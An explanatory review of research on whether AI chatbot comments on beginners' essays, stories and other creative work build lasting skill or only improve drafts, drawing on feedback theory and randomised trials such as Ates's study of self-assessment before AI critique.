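# AI chatbots as critics for beginners in writing, art and craft: do they build skill or replace it?

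## What critique is meant to teach, and how learning is measured

AI critique is commentary from a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, on something a person has made, like an essay, a short story, a poster or a pot. The person then decides what to change. In ghostwriting, the other common use, the chatbot produces all or most of the work, and the person accepts or edits it. Novice creators, meaning people still learning to write, draw, design or make things, use chatbots in both ways, in school and out of it.

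Art and design schools have long taught through the studio critique, or "crit", in which teachers and classmates discuss a student's work while it is under way and again when it is complete. Writing teachers comment on drafts. A person who writes stories in the evenings may have access to neither, but a chatbot will comment on any draft at any hour. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot's comments make beginners better at making and judging work alone or only improve the piece they are working on.

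### One passage, five responses

Suppose a beginner has written the opening of a short story. The passage is invented, and so are the responses that follow it.

> It was a cold rainy night and Denise felt very sad. She went into the kitchen to make tea. She was thinking about her brother, who died in the spring. She got two cups out of the cupboard by mistake. This made her feel sad so she put one back, and she drank her tea and thought about how much she missed him.

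The second cup is the best detail in the passage, but the writer hasn't noticed this. A chatbot could respond in at least five ways.

- A rewrite. The chatbot returns finished prose: "Rain on the window. Denise filled the kettle, took down two cups, and put one back."
- A specific fix. "Cut the words about feeling sad and end the paragraph when she puts the cup back."
- A comment that points to a problem. "The passage names Denise's grief three times, which weakens the one moment that shows it."
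- A question. "If you took out every word for a feeling, which sentence would still tell a reader that Denise is grieving?"
- A comment that comes only after the writer has judged the passage. The chatbot asks what works and what doesn't. The writer answers that the rain sets the mood and the business with the tea is dull. Then the chatbot comments: the rain is the most ordinary line here, and the tea contains the best one.

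Each kind of feedback on the list leaves the writer more to do than the one before it. A writer given a rewrite only has to accept or refuse it. A writer given a fix has some deleting to do, and may wonder why. A comment about the problem leaves the writer to find where it occurs and choose a repair, and a question also leaves the writer to work out what the problem is. A writer who judges the work first does the whole job once, badly, and then sees where that judgement went wrong.

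This ordering is rough. Having the writer judge first affects when the chatbot gives feedback, so it could still follow the writer's verdict with a fix or even a rewrite. More work for the writer is also not always better, since a beginner who cannot see any candidate for "the one sentence" gets nothing from the question.

Researchers in design education describe much the same range of feedback. For *VizCrit*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a visual design tool that gives feedback at three levels. It can state a textbook principle, mark up the learner's own layout to draw attention to that principle, or mark a fault and propose a change. The tool draws on the educational researcher Shute's distinction between directive feedback, which tells learners what to fix, and facilitative feedback, which prompts them to make their own corrections. The nine expert designers whom Li and colleagues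 interviewed said they usually shift between levels when giving feedback. One conversation with a chatbot can likewise include all five kinds of response, so an experiment that restricts the AI to one kind is simpler than ordinary use at home.

### Why a better draft does not prove a better writer

The chatbot's rewrite improves the Denise passage at once, but the chatbot did the work. Comments are less clear-cut, because the writer makes the changes. Even so, the new draft shows what the writer could do with the help of comments on one afternoon. Researchers call the improvement from first draft to reworked draft the revision gain. It is easy to measure, which is one reason so many studies measure it.

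Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that can be observed during practice or straight after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that helps people remember over the long term and use a skill in new settings. Either can improve without the other. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days, and one group found no food at the end until day 11. Until then, these rats made as many errors as rats that never got food. Once food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had been fed there all along, because they had been learning the maze before their performance improved.

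The opposite case matters more for AI critique. People who practise one thing over and over in a block usually do better during the session than people who spread the practice out, but worse later. Soderstrom and Bjork also review evidence that learners take smooth practice as a sign that they are learning, and so can come to prefer the less effective way of practising. A survey in which students report that a chatbot taught them a great deal is therefore weak evidence by itself that it did. Most of the experiments in the review tested movements and verbal memory, and the results may differ for story writing, but the measurement problem is the same.

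To show whether chatbot criticism improves the writer and not just the draft, a trial has to assign students at random, then test them on a new task without AI, which is known as an unassisted test. Random assignment matters because students who seek out criticism are probably keener than those who don't, and might have improved anyway. The task has to be new because a writer asked to redo the same story can reproduce the chatbot's suggestions from memory. Researchers are looking for transfer, which means applying what someone learned on one piece to another. For example, a writer who learned to convey feeling through an object in one story might do the same in a story about a football match.

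The last requirement is a delay before the test. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, explained that the delay lets the temporary effects of feedback wear off, so that what remains is the learning. They wrote that almost all experiments on feedback and movement skills had ignored this. Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, describes a similar gap in research on AI feedback. That study randomly assigned 48 university course sections to different kinds of feedback and ended with a delayed transfer test without AI. Even a trial with all four features can mislead if one group works longer. Ates concedes that students who must judge their own work before seeing AI comments may also spend more time on the task, so any advantage must be attributed to the whole procedure rather than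 to the self-assessment alone.

### Reading an effect size

Studies use different marking scales, so researchers compare results using effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread. Researchers write it as d, as g (d with a small-sample correction) or as a number of SDs.

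Say 200 beginners each write a new story without AI, a month after half of them have spent a term with AI critique. Markers who don't know who was in which group score the stories out of 100. The critique group averages 64 and the others 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Then

d = (64 − 60) / 10 = 0.4.

If scores had spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 20, the same four points would give 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve and d = 0.4, a randomly chosen writer from the critique group will have a better story than a randomly chosen writer from the other group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

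Suppose the researchers had also marked the drafts that students revised during the term, and the critique group led by 12 points on those, an effect of 1.2. Both effects would be accurate for the same students, but quoting the 1.2 as evidence of learning would overstate the learning threefold.

Small studies settle little because they can reliably detect only large effects. By the standard calculation, a trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 100 in each for an effect of 0.4. With 16 in each group, it has that chance only if the effect is about one standard deviation or larger. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study that small doesn't rule out a useful benefit or harm.

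### What a learner has to do with feedback

Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, tried to explain why students often improve little or not at all even when they get regular, accurate feedback. He argued that to improve, learners must meet three conditions at once: they must know what good work looks like, compare their current work with that standard, and act to narrow the gap. For the Denise passage, the writer needs to have some idea of how good fiction handles grief, see where the passage falls short, and know a change that would help, such as cutting the explanation. A bare grade gives a student almost nothing to act on. Sadler called information that never leads to a change "dangling data".

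The comparison is hard because the standards for creative work are not a checklist. Sadler gathered at least 50 published criteria for judging written composition, from accuracy to flair. Many of them overlap, and most are a matter of degree. A student whose teacher writes "not coherent" on an essay may not know what that means for that essay. Sadler argued that people learn such meanings by judging many real pieces alongside someone more experienced. He therefore recommended that students assess one another's work, which answers the same task as their own, shows them a wide range of faults and solutions, and is easier to judge with detachment. He thought art and craft students had an advantage because they work in open studios and workshops, where they see what others make and hear the teacher's verdicts. Writers mostly work in private, as does a potter who photographs a bowl at home and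 sends it to a chatbot.

Sadler distinguished feedback, which comes from outside, from self-monitoring, in which learners generate the information themselves. Much teaching aims to move students from feedback to self-monitoring. Later writers call the underlying ability evaluative judgement, which means being able to tell how good a piece of work is, including one's own. Tai and colleagues (2018), in *Developing evaluative judgement*, argue that universities should make it a goal in its own right. Judging work is a different ability from making it. Sadler pointed to art critics, who may be highly skilled at judging work they could not produce themselves. He held that judgement is necessary but not sufficient for improvement, so a full study of AI critique would test both what people can make afterwards and how well they can judge.

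Sadler also doubted that anyone could automate such feedback, because it involves so many interlocking criteria. That doubt is now at least partly out of date, since chatbots can produce detailed comments on nearly any draft. His original puzzle remains, because it arose even when the feedback was accurate.

### Feedback that does harm

Feedback can lower performance as well as raise it. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations and found an average benefit of d = 0.41, but more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Neither chance variation between samples nor whether the feedback was positive or negative accounted for this. The studies predate chatbots by decades and measured performance, so they don't show how much people learned. A reasonable first guess is that AI critique also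 helps on average, but this can't be taken for granted.

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments on movement skills in which learners were given "knowledge of results", meaning they were told after an attempt how far off it was. They proposed what researchers now call the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt steers learners towards the target and cuts errors quickly, but that learners come to rely on it, pay less attention to how the movement felt, and never learn to detect errors unaided, so their skill suffers when the feedback stops. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that such feedback helps when learners use it to reduce error and harms when they rely on it.

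The evidence that frequent feedback breeds over-reliance is weaker than the hypothesis's standing in textbooks, and people who worry about writers running every paragraph past a chatbot could easily lean on it too hard. In two early experiments, people who heard their results on only 10% of attempts did worse in practice than people who heard them every time, but better on a later test with no feedback. The 10% group had also made many more attempts, which could explain its later advantage. Schmidt and Shapiro removed that flaw in their first experiment, in which 48 students practised moving a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. In two groups of 16, every student made 102 attempts, with one group hearing their times after every attempt and the other after every third. Two days later, without feedback, the every-third group was slightly more accurate,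 but the difference was not statistically significant. Schmidt and Shapiro still concluded from their experiments as a whole that frequent feedback can breed over-reliance.

McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) later combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*. They found no significant effect of giving less feedback, either during practice or on a delayed test, but judged the studies severely underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effects they were looking for. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covered 37 studies and put the advantage of less feedback at g = 0.21 on a delayed test and 0.06 on an immediate one. The larger advantage on the delayed test fits the guidance hypothesis, but the difference could easily be chance (p =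 0.47). For writing or drawing, the guidance hypothesis is a plausible worry by analogy, but the case for simply rationing feedback is weak.

What learners do before feedback arrives may matter more than how often it comes. In *Estimation of error followed by knowledge of results*, 52 novices practised producing a set amount of force. Those who first estimated their own error learned more, whether they then heard the true result after every attempt or every second one. In an earlier experiment by Guadagnoli and Kohl, feedback after every attempt produced the best retention when learners estimated their error first, and the worst when they didn't. These are small studies of simple physical tasks, but they are the closest this literature comes to asking the writer to judge the Denise passage before the chatbot comments.

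### Two expectations

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. Much of it is harmless, as when a writer lets software check spelling. The terms for its harmful effects come from medical education, where trainees reason about patients with AI at hand. In *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use*, Abdulnour and colleagues (2025) warn that offloading complex work such as clinical reasoning can lead to deskilling, the loss of abilities a person once had, and never-skilling, the failure to develop them at all. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) lists both, along with mis-skilling, which means learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools. Novice creators have little skill to lose, so never-skilling is the larger risk for them. Data on these effects are scarce even in medicine, as an article in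 the journal JMIR notes, and reports often seem to conflict.

This leads to two conflicting expectations about AI critique. The hopeful one is that chatbots can give beginners feedback most of them would never otherwise get, by describing the standard, showing where each draft misses it and suggesting what to try. The worried one is that beginners need to practise finding faults themselves, so a chatbot that always finds them will improve the drafts without improving the writer's ability to spot faults.

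The hopeful and worried views both predict better drafts, so revision gain cannot show which is right. They differ on how learners will do in an unassisted test, especially when the chatbot has been rewriting their drafts and so doing all the judging and making. Even then, the hopeful view has some support, since a learner can study a good rewrite as a model. Sadler similarly defended copying because students may learn something valuable from it and the teacher can wean them off it later. Evidence against the hopeful view would be a group whose drafts improved all term but who then wrote no better alone than anyone else. The worried view would be weakened if beginners who had comments on every draft still wrote better a month later, on a new subject, without the chatbot.

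## School essays revised with AI comments

The hopeful view is that beginners who get comments on their drafts will later write better on their own. School essays are convenient for testing this because a whole class can answer the same prompt and be graded with the same marking scheme.

### One round of comments from GPT-3.5

Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, asked 459 German upper-secondary students of English as a foreign language to write an argumentative essay in English. About 200 of them then revised their essays with comments from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The other 250 or so got only a general instruction to revise. A scoring program trained on essays marked by experts graded the texts.

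Essays revised with comments were better than those revised without them (d = 0.19), so a student with comments would beat one without about 55 times in 100. The comments also raised students' motivation (d = 0.36) and positive emotions (d = 0.34). *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such trials and reports that students, unsurprisingly, rated the comments far more useful than the bare instruction (d = 1.19), an effect about six times as large as the gain in essay quality.

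All the students then wrote a second essay on a different topic, to test whether any improvement carried over. The students who had received AI comments wrote no better on the new topic than the others, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet that interviewed Meyer.

The finding that students who got AI comments did no better on a new topic is uncertain. The figures in Chen and colleagues' review put them ahead by d = 0.13. If the comments had done nothing, a gap at least that large would still turn up about one time in four (p = 0.259). Working back from that p-value, the result fits any true effect between about −0.10 and 0.36. The comments may have taught nothing that lasted beyond the draft, or most of the small gain on the draft (0.19) may have carried over to the new topic. AI comments may improve the essay and not the writer, but this trial's 459 students were too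 few to show it.

The model, GPT-3.5, powered ChatGPT when it first appeared, and OpenAI and its rivals have since replaced it several times. Better comments might well produce a larger revision gain. It is harder to guess whether they would help on the second essay, because more precise comments also leave the student less to find alone.

Meyer's team compared AI comments with no comments, so the trial cannot show how a teacher's comments would have done. Other studies give a rough idea. Jansen, an educational psychologist on the team, describes showing 89 trainee teachers comments on students' arguments, half written by an AI and half by experienced teachers, without telling them which were which. They rated the teachers' comments significantly higher, but liked the AI's well enough for the researchers to try them in class. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial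 intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in performance between students who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback (g = 0.25).

Good comments also don't help a student who ignores them. In *Generative AI offers more but students revise less*, a randomised study of 70 graduate students in three groups, the AI gave more feedback than the teachers did, but students used it less when they revised. With groups this small, the result is weak evidence at most.

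### Comments without praise

Chatbots tend to open with compliments, even on poor work. Meyer told GPT-3.5 to go straight to constructive criticism. According to The Hechinger Report, she took the idea from a 2023 study of what motivates students to revise. In that study, when teachers began with general praise, students thought their work was already good enough and put less effort into rewriting it.

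The students in Meyer's trial revised their essays, and the essays improved. But no group got the same comments with praise added, so it's unclear whether leaving it out helped. The teachers who saw the comments "wondered about why the feedback was so negative," Meyer said, and asked her to put the praise back.

*The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a symposium of 50 feedback researchers, who judged the evidence on praise to be mixed. Praise can help when it recognises something the student controls, such as effort or strategy, or when it signals progress. It can reduce engagement when it implies that the student has already reached the goal. In one study presented at the symposium, negative feedback lowered students' belief in their own ability and made them feel threatened, and they then didn't use it. The researchers also wondered whether praise from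 a machine would feel authentic enough to motivate anyone.

There is a reasonably good case against comments like "Great job!", but a much weaker one against all praise. In the story about Denise from the previous section, praising the second cup as the best detail in the passage would also point out something the writer hadn't noticed.

### Who gains

An average effect of 0.19 could mean that everyone improved slightly or that some students improved a lot and others not at all. The same researchers have since looked at several ways students differ.

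*Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) studied how well students judge their own writing, a part of evaluative judgement. In the study, 459 students rated their own essay after the first draft and again after revising it, with or without GPT-3.5 comments. Overall, the comments did not make students' self-ratings significantly more accurate. Students who had misjudged their first draft became more accurate with comments than similar students without them, but students who had judged it well became less accurate.

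The loss among the good judges comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not planned, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it counts against the hopeful view. My guess is that a student who rightly thinks her essay is decent may read a list of its faults and conclude that it is worse than it is. If so, that would be a drawback of leaving out praise.

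In *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*, Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 801 secondary students who wrote argumentative texts. On the second text, one group got AI comments and the other got prompts to produce feedback on their own writing, which is a tougher comparison than just telling them to revise. The AI comments helped most for students with weaker writing skills who were also less receptive to feedback, while stronger writers gained more from the prompts.

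This result makes sense if comments point out faults the writer can't see. A weak writer may reread an essay and see nothing wrong, while a strong writer finds plenty and mainly needs a push to look. The result also runs against a common worry that new teaching tools help the best students most. But the students benefited while revising with help, and the experiment doesn't show whether the weaker writers could later find such faults on their own. Meyer remains concerned about giving these tools to very weak writers and to young children who lack basic writing skills. The Hechinger Report quotes her as saying that using them too early "could be detrimental". Her concern is compatible with Jansen's result, since struggling secondary students can already write some kind of essay.

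The effect of AI comments on confidence varies between students too. In *For Whom Does AI Feedback Support Writing Self-Efficacy?*, Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026) compared about 400 students who got AI comments with about 400 who reread their own text to produce feedback. The effect on students' belief in their ability to write ranged from d = +0.4 for some to −0.2 for others. Students with strong performance goals, who care most about how their ability compares or appears, ended up less confident with AI comments than with their own. In *Automated feedback on argumentative writing*, Jansen, Bahr and colleagues (2026) studied 1,507 students who all received automated comments and found that a student's general receptivity to feedback was related to how well they revised.

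### Thirty-three studies pooled

Trials of this size leave a lot uncertain, so it helps to combine them. *Automated feedback and writing* (Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer, 2023) pooled 20 studies of automated writing tools and found a medium effect of g = 0.55, though results varied widely between studies. The paper predates most research on chatbots.

*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (Scherer, Graham and Busse, *Assessing Writing*, April 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments and quasi-experiments from 2011 to the end of 2024. The studies took place at secondary schools and universities, covered five European languages, and tested tools ranging from grammar checkers to chatbots. The overall effect on writing was g = 0.36.

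They separated surface features, such as grammar and spelling, from deep ones, such as structure, content and coherence. They also separated posttests, given when the period of feedback ends, from maintenance tests, given some time later. A maintenance test is the same as the delayed test that Schmidt and Shapiro recommended. It doesn't have to involve a new task, so it doesn't always measure transfer.

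| Effect of automated feedback (g) | Posttest | Maintenance test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features (grammar, spelling) | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Deep features (structure, content, coherence) | 0.31 | 0.54 |

In the meta-analysis, students' grammar and spelling improved while they had the tool, but the improvement was gone at the later test. Their structure and content improved by the same amount, and that gain was still there afterwards. A possible reason is that grammar checkers usually supply the correction, so the student only has to accept it. Reorganising an essay takes more work, and students may learn something by moving the paragraphs around themselves. This explanation fits the worried view, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

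The 0.54 is higher than the figure at posttest, but this more likely reflects a different mix of studies than continued improvement after the feedback stopped. Most researchers don't return for a later test, and those who do may run longer or better courses. It is safer to conclude that deep gains lasted, without assuming they increased.

There is less evidence on chatbots, as ChatGPT had been public for only about two years when the search for studies ended. Grammarly, a widely used writing checker, and Pigai, another automated feedback tool, each had a statistically significant benefit, and ChatGPT did not. But the differences between the tools were not significant, so the data don't show that ChatGPT is worse than Grammarly. Scherer and colleagues also report that little of the learning transferred to new writing tasks. Learners writing in a second language seemed to benefit most, with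 a gain of 0.46 on deep features. Meyer's students belong to that group, so a beginner writing stories in her first language might well gain less.

### When a person chooses the comments

AI comments can reach learners through a teacher. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built FeedbackWriter, which drafts comments that a teaching assistant can adopt, edit or dismiss. They tried it in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants.

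FeedbackWriter, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, worked through the marking criteria one at a time. For each criterion it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion, and drafted a comment. If the essay fell short, the comment had to hint at the gap without giving the answer. One assignment asked about policy after shoppers switched to oat milk. When a student wrote nothing about almond milk, FeedbackWriter suggested asking how the two drinks are related in terms of consumer choice. The comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant put something in it.

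For the first of two assignments, some assistants used FeedbackWriter and the others wrote comments without AI, and for the second they swapped. The assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgements. Using FeedbackWriter didn't save them any time, but they gave longer comments with it, averaging 286 words an essay against 157 without it.

Students who got the AI-assisted comments scored about 5 points out of 100 higher on their revisions, after adjusting for their first drafts. Lu and colleagues report this as d = 0.50, but dividing 5 points by the standard deviation of the final scores, 17 points, gives about 0.3. The larger figure probably reflects their statistical model, which removes differences between students. GPT-4o marked the essays and agreed with a human expert on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements, which is decent. However, it used the same criteria the comments addressed, so the scores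 may have risen more than a reader would notice.

The day after the final draft was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the economics in the assignment. The two groups did about equally well. The raw averages were 59% with FeedbackWriter and 56% without, but they differed because a larger share of the students without it took the second quiz, on which scores were much lower. After adjustment, the difference was −0.7 points and not significant (p = 0.31).

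That adjustment also holds constant the quality of the final draft, which FeedbackWriter had raised, so the figure leaves out any learning that came through a better draft. Adding it back changes almost nothing, because each extra point on the draft went with about 0.09 more points on the quiz. Five points on the draft therefore correspond to less than half a point on the quiz.

In the trial, better comments improved the revision much more than they improved what students knew the next day. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students only one chance to practise each idea. The trial doesn't show that students learned nothing from feedback, because the control group also had comments, from trained assistants, and the quiz tested economics, not writing. No group got comments straight from the AI, as most people using a chatbot at home would.

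Students revised better when their assistants adopted more of the AI's critical comments, but adopting more of its positive comments made no difference. The assistants chose which comments to adopt, so this is only a correlation.

### Carrying comments into later work

Some of the better evidence on whether the benefits of AI comments last comes from programming, where an automatic checker can score every attempt. In 2025, Maciej Pankiewicz of the University of Pennsylvania and his co-author Baker ran a trial with 248 students on an introductory course at a European university. One group got GPT-4o's explanations of the errors in their code as well as the standard messages. In a test without AI two months after the first one, that group did not score significantly higher than the rest (p = 0.427), but it finished faster, in 27 minutes against 33.

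A trial by Zhou and colleagues switched the comments on and off within each part of a course. The 257 students did 141 programming tasks, and half of them had GPT-4 comments on the first 72. With the comments on, they got somewhat better final scores and spent less time stuck. Nobody had comments on the remaining 69 tasks, and almost all of the advantage disappeared. Chen and colleagues, who summarise both trials, also describe one with a more positive result. After 269 trainee teachers analysed a classroom case, Kinder and colleagues gave them either GPT-4 comments on their analysis or a standard explanation written by experts. The trainees then analysed a new case, which two people marked without knowing which feedback each trainee had received. The GPT-4 group justified their decisions slightly better (equivalent to roughly d = 0.26) but were no more likely to make the right decision.

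Kinder's result is a small piece of evidence that learning from one round of comments can transfer to a new case, even when compared with a serious alternative. The new case was the same kind of task as the old one, which probably helped.

### How much one round can show

A single round of comments can show whether students are able to use them, but it is a poor test of whether comments teach, because any lasting effect is likely to be small and hard to detect. If the true effect on a new topic is the 0.13 that Meyer's team observed, a trial would need about 930 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly four times as many as the team had. Larger trials would help, but more rounds would probably help more, since people who are trying to learn use comments repeatedly.

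Nobody knows how many rounds of AI comments it would take to improve a student's writing permanently. More rounds could also make students reliant on the comments, as people worried about AI feedback predict, and a single session is too short to reveal this. Students may also have engaged with the comments because they were new, and would tire of them by the tenth essay. Meyer plans to study this next. The researchers at the *Future of Feedback* symposium called for large randomised trials across many sites and for studies that follow students over time.

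## Judging your own draft before the AI does

The one-round trial in German schools did not show whether students learn anything lasting from AI comments. Ates ran a longer experiment, with three rounds of drafting and revising and a later unassisted test. It also compared reading the AI critique straight away with assessing your own draft before reading the same critique.

The 1,176 students were in their first year at four universities, taking compulsory biology, chemistry or physics courses. Ates randomly assigned their 48 course sections to four kinds of feedback. Assigning whole sections rather than individual students made it harder for classmates to share comments across groups.

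The students wrote scientific arguments in which they had to make a claim about a laboratory result or a public question involving science, support it with evidence, explain their reasoning and address limitations or rival explanations. In each round they had three days to write a draft of 350 to 500 words, two days to go through the feedback and three more to revise. The study took ten weeks.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5, which Ates set up to comment but not rewrite. It picked out strengths, weaknesses, missing evidence and unsupported claims, suggested kinds of revision and asked follow-up questions.

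### Four kinds of feedback

- Peers only. Students commented on classmates' drafts using a shared template, received comments from two classmates, and revised.
- Direct AI. Students submitted a draft, read GPT-5's comments and revised.
- Self-assessment, then AI. Students first assessed their own draft against the marking criteria. Only then did they see GPT-5's comments and revise.
- Self-assessment, peers, AI and a memo. Students assessed their own draft, got comments from two classmates, then got GPT-5's. Before submitting, they wrote a memo of 100 to 150 words explaining which suggestions they had accepted, rejected or modified.

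Self-assessment followed by AI is close to the last of the five responses to the Denise passage, in which the chatbot comments only after the writer has judged the work. The students without a memo, including the direct AI group, still had to explain some of their decisions in a shorter note with each final draft. The note named their main change, the feedback or judgement behind it, and one suggestion they had accepted, modified or rejected.

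Markers scored each text from 4 to 16 points. The revision gains below are averages over the three rounds. In week 10, about two weeks after the last round, students wrote an argument on a new topic, under supervision and without AI or the internet.

| Feedback | Revision gain (points) | Unassisted test on a new topic (4–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Peers only | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| Direct AI | 3.41 | 11.46 |
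| Self-assessment, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, peers, AI and memo | 4.31 | 12.88 |

### Better drafts, no better alone

The direct AI group scored 0.57 points higher than the peer feedback group on the drafts (d = 0.25, p = 0.002) but 0.36 points lower on the unassisted test.

That shortfall was not significant (p = 0.149). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 points worse to 0.13 better, so direct AI may have left students somewhat weaker on their own than peer feedback did, or about the same. Ates planned the study to detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations, and this one was only 0.12. The result doesn't prove that AI comments damage writing. But an advantage close to the 0.57 points that students had on their drafts is well outside the interval, so the drafts were a misleading measure of what direct AI had taught.

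The evidence for judging first is much stronger. On the unassisted test, students who had assessed their own drafts before seeing AI comments scored 1.15 points higher than the direct AI group (d = 0.39), and the memo group scored 1.42 points higher (d = 0.48). Both groups beat the peer group. The memo group was slightly ahead of the self-assessment group on drafts and on the test, but neither difference was significant. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the self-assessment, which is also the easiest part to arrange because it needs no classmates.

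The peer group also did some judging, because its members reviewed other students' drafts. Only the direct AI group revised without first judging anyone's work. This fits Sadler's argument that people learn standards by applying them to many real pieces, and it may explain why the peer group kept up on the test even though its drafts improved less in revision.

### Why judging first might help

Ates proposes that students who judge their own drafts first make better use of feedback (uptake) and do more to plan, check and adjust their work (self-regulated learning). Both were higher in the groups that assessed their own drafts. In interviews, students from these groups described the AI's comments as something to compare with their own view, not as an answer key. Some in the direct AI group found the comments useful but too directive.

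To test this explanation, Ates used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through intermediate steps. Uptake and self-regulation together accounted for about 0.50 points, or a little over two-fifths, of self-assessment's 1.15-point lead over direct AI on the unassisted test.

That figure does not prove that using feedback well improves test writing, because Ates randomised the kind of feedback students received, not how well they used it. Conscientious students probably read comments closely and also write well in tests, so a mediation analysis can easily make close reading look like the cause of good writing.

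The measure of uptake also favours the groups with more to do. It included the time students spent viewing feedback, and the memo group had more to view. It also included whether a revision matched a point in the student's feedback record. The memo group's records contained classmates' comments, the student's own assessment and the memo itself, so there was far more for a revision to match. Some of the extra uptake would appear even if all students had read their feedback with equal care. Ates describes the mediation results as associations consistent with the proposed process, not as a proven causal chain.

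Direct AI's disadvantage on the unassisted test was larger among students who had scored low on a 22-item questionnaire at the start (p = 0.037). The questionnaire covered feedback literacy, meaning how well students understand, judge and act on feedback. This difference may help explain the disadvantage, but it could be a fluke, because Ates had not registered the analysis in advance and it was the only significant result among several similar ones.

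If Ates's result is real, it complicates the finding by Jansen and colleagues that AI comments help weaker and less receptive writers more than prompts to produce their own feedback do. Jansen and colleagues looked at texts written with help, while Ates looked at a test taken without it. The students who most need AI critique to fix a draft may also learn least from it when they haven't tried to judge the draft themselves.

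### What else could explain the result

The groups that did better had more to do, and the extra time alone could explain their advantage. Unlike the peer group, the AI groups were also trained to use the tool.

There is some evidence that reflecting on mistakes can take time away from useful practice. In *Benefit or Bottleneck?*, Paulo Carvalho and Michael Asher of Carnegie Mellon University gave adults eight minutes to learn some Python programming, with AI feedback on each exercise. Some went straight on to the next exercise, while others first had to compare their answer with a corrected version and type an explanation of what had gone wrong. According to the university's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows*, the people who spent more time reflecting learned no more, and sometimes less, because they got through fewer exercises.

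This is a useful warning, but it doesn't contradict Ates. The Python learners reflected after seeing the correct answer, when there was little left to judge, and reflecting took up a large share of a very short session. Someone who has spent three evenings on a story loses little by spending ten minutes deciding what is wrong with it before asking a chatbot. Someone doing quick daily sketches, though, might learn more from another sketch than from a written assessment of the last one.

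Every group in Ates's study received feedback, so the study can show that some kinds of feedback worked better than others, but not how much any of them helped. All four groups scored higher on the unassisted test than on a similar test in week 1, when the average was 10.5 out of 16. The direct AI group gained about one point and the memo group more than two. But the two tests used different tasks, and a term of science classes would probably have improved students' arguments anyway.

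Scientific argument differs from creative work too, because it has agreed parts and a student can check whether evidence is missing. Beginners find it harder to assess a poem or a glaze, and their early judgement might be too far off for comparing it with the AI's to be useful. The experiment also tested only what students could write, so any improvement in their evaluative judgement is an assumption.

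Finally, this is a single study by a single author. Ates describes the p-values as corrected for the number of comparisons, but they match uncorrected ones. Correcting for all six comparisons leaves the main results on the unassisted test significant, but weakens the memo group's lead over direct AI on a separate test of science concepts, from p = 0.014 to about 0.056. The main paper also omits the scores from another AI-free writing task that students did in week 9. However, Ates registered the main outcomes and comparisons before analysing the results, and few studies of AI feedback are this large.

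### Other trials

Nobody seems to have repeated Ates's design yet, and the nearest comparison on drafts found the opposite. Weidlich et al. (2025), in *Teacher, peer or AI*, randomly assigned 90 students to feedback from a teacher, a peer or a chatbot, without telling them which. The teacher's feedback improved their scientific argumentation most and the chatbot's least, although students rated the teacher's feedback as less fair and harder to accept. The sample was small, so this is only a mild reason to doubt that direct AI beats peers on a draft.

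*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial in a graduate data science course at the University of Michigan. Students looked at faulty code and wrote a hint to help its author fix it. This is a little like writing a critique, because they had to find the fault and explain it without giving away the answer. Of the 97 students, some worked alone, some could open a hint by OpenAI's GPT-4 whenever they liked, and some had to write their own hint before seeing GPT-4's and revising. GPT-4 supplied its own hints rather than comments on the students' hints.

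Students who wrote their own hints before getting AI help produced the best final hints. About 45% of the hints by students working alone identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% when students had AI on demand and 12.5% when they wrote first. Students who wrote first typically spent 28 minutes on the first assignment, while the others spent 11 or 12, but the gap had mostly closed by the second.

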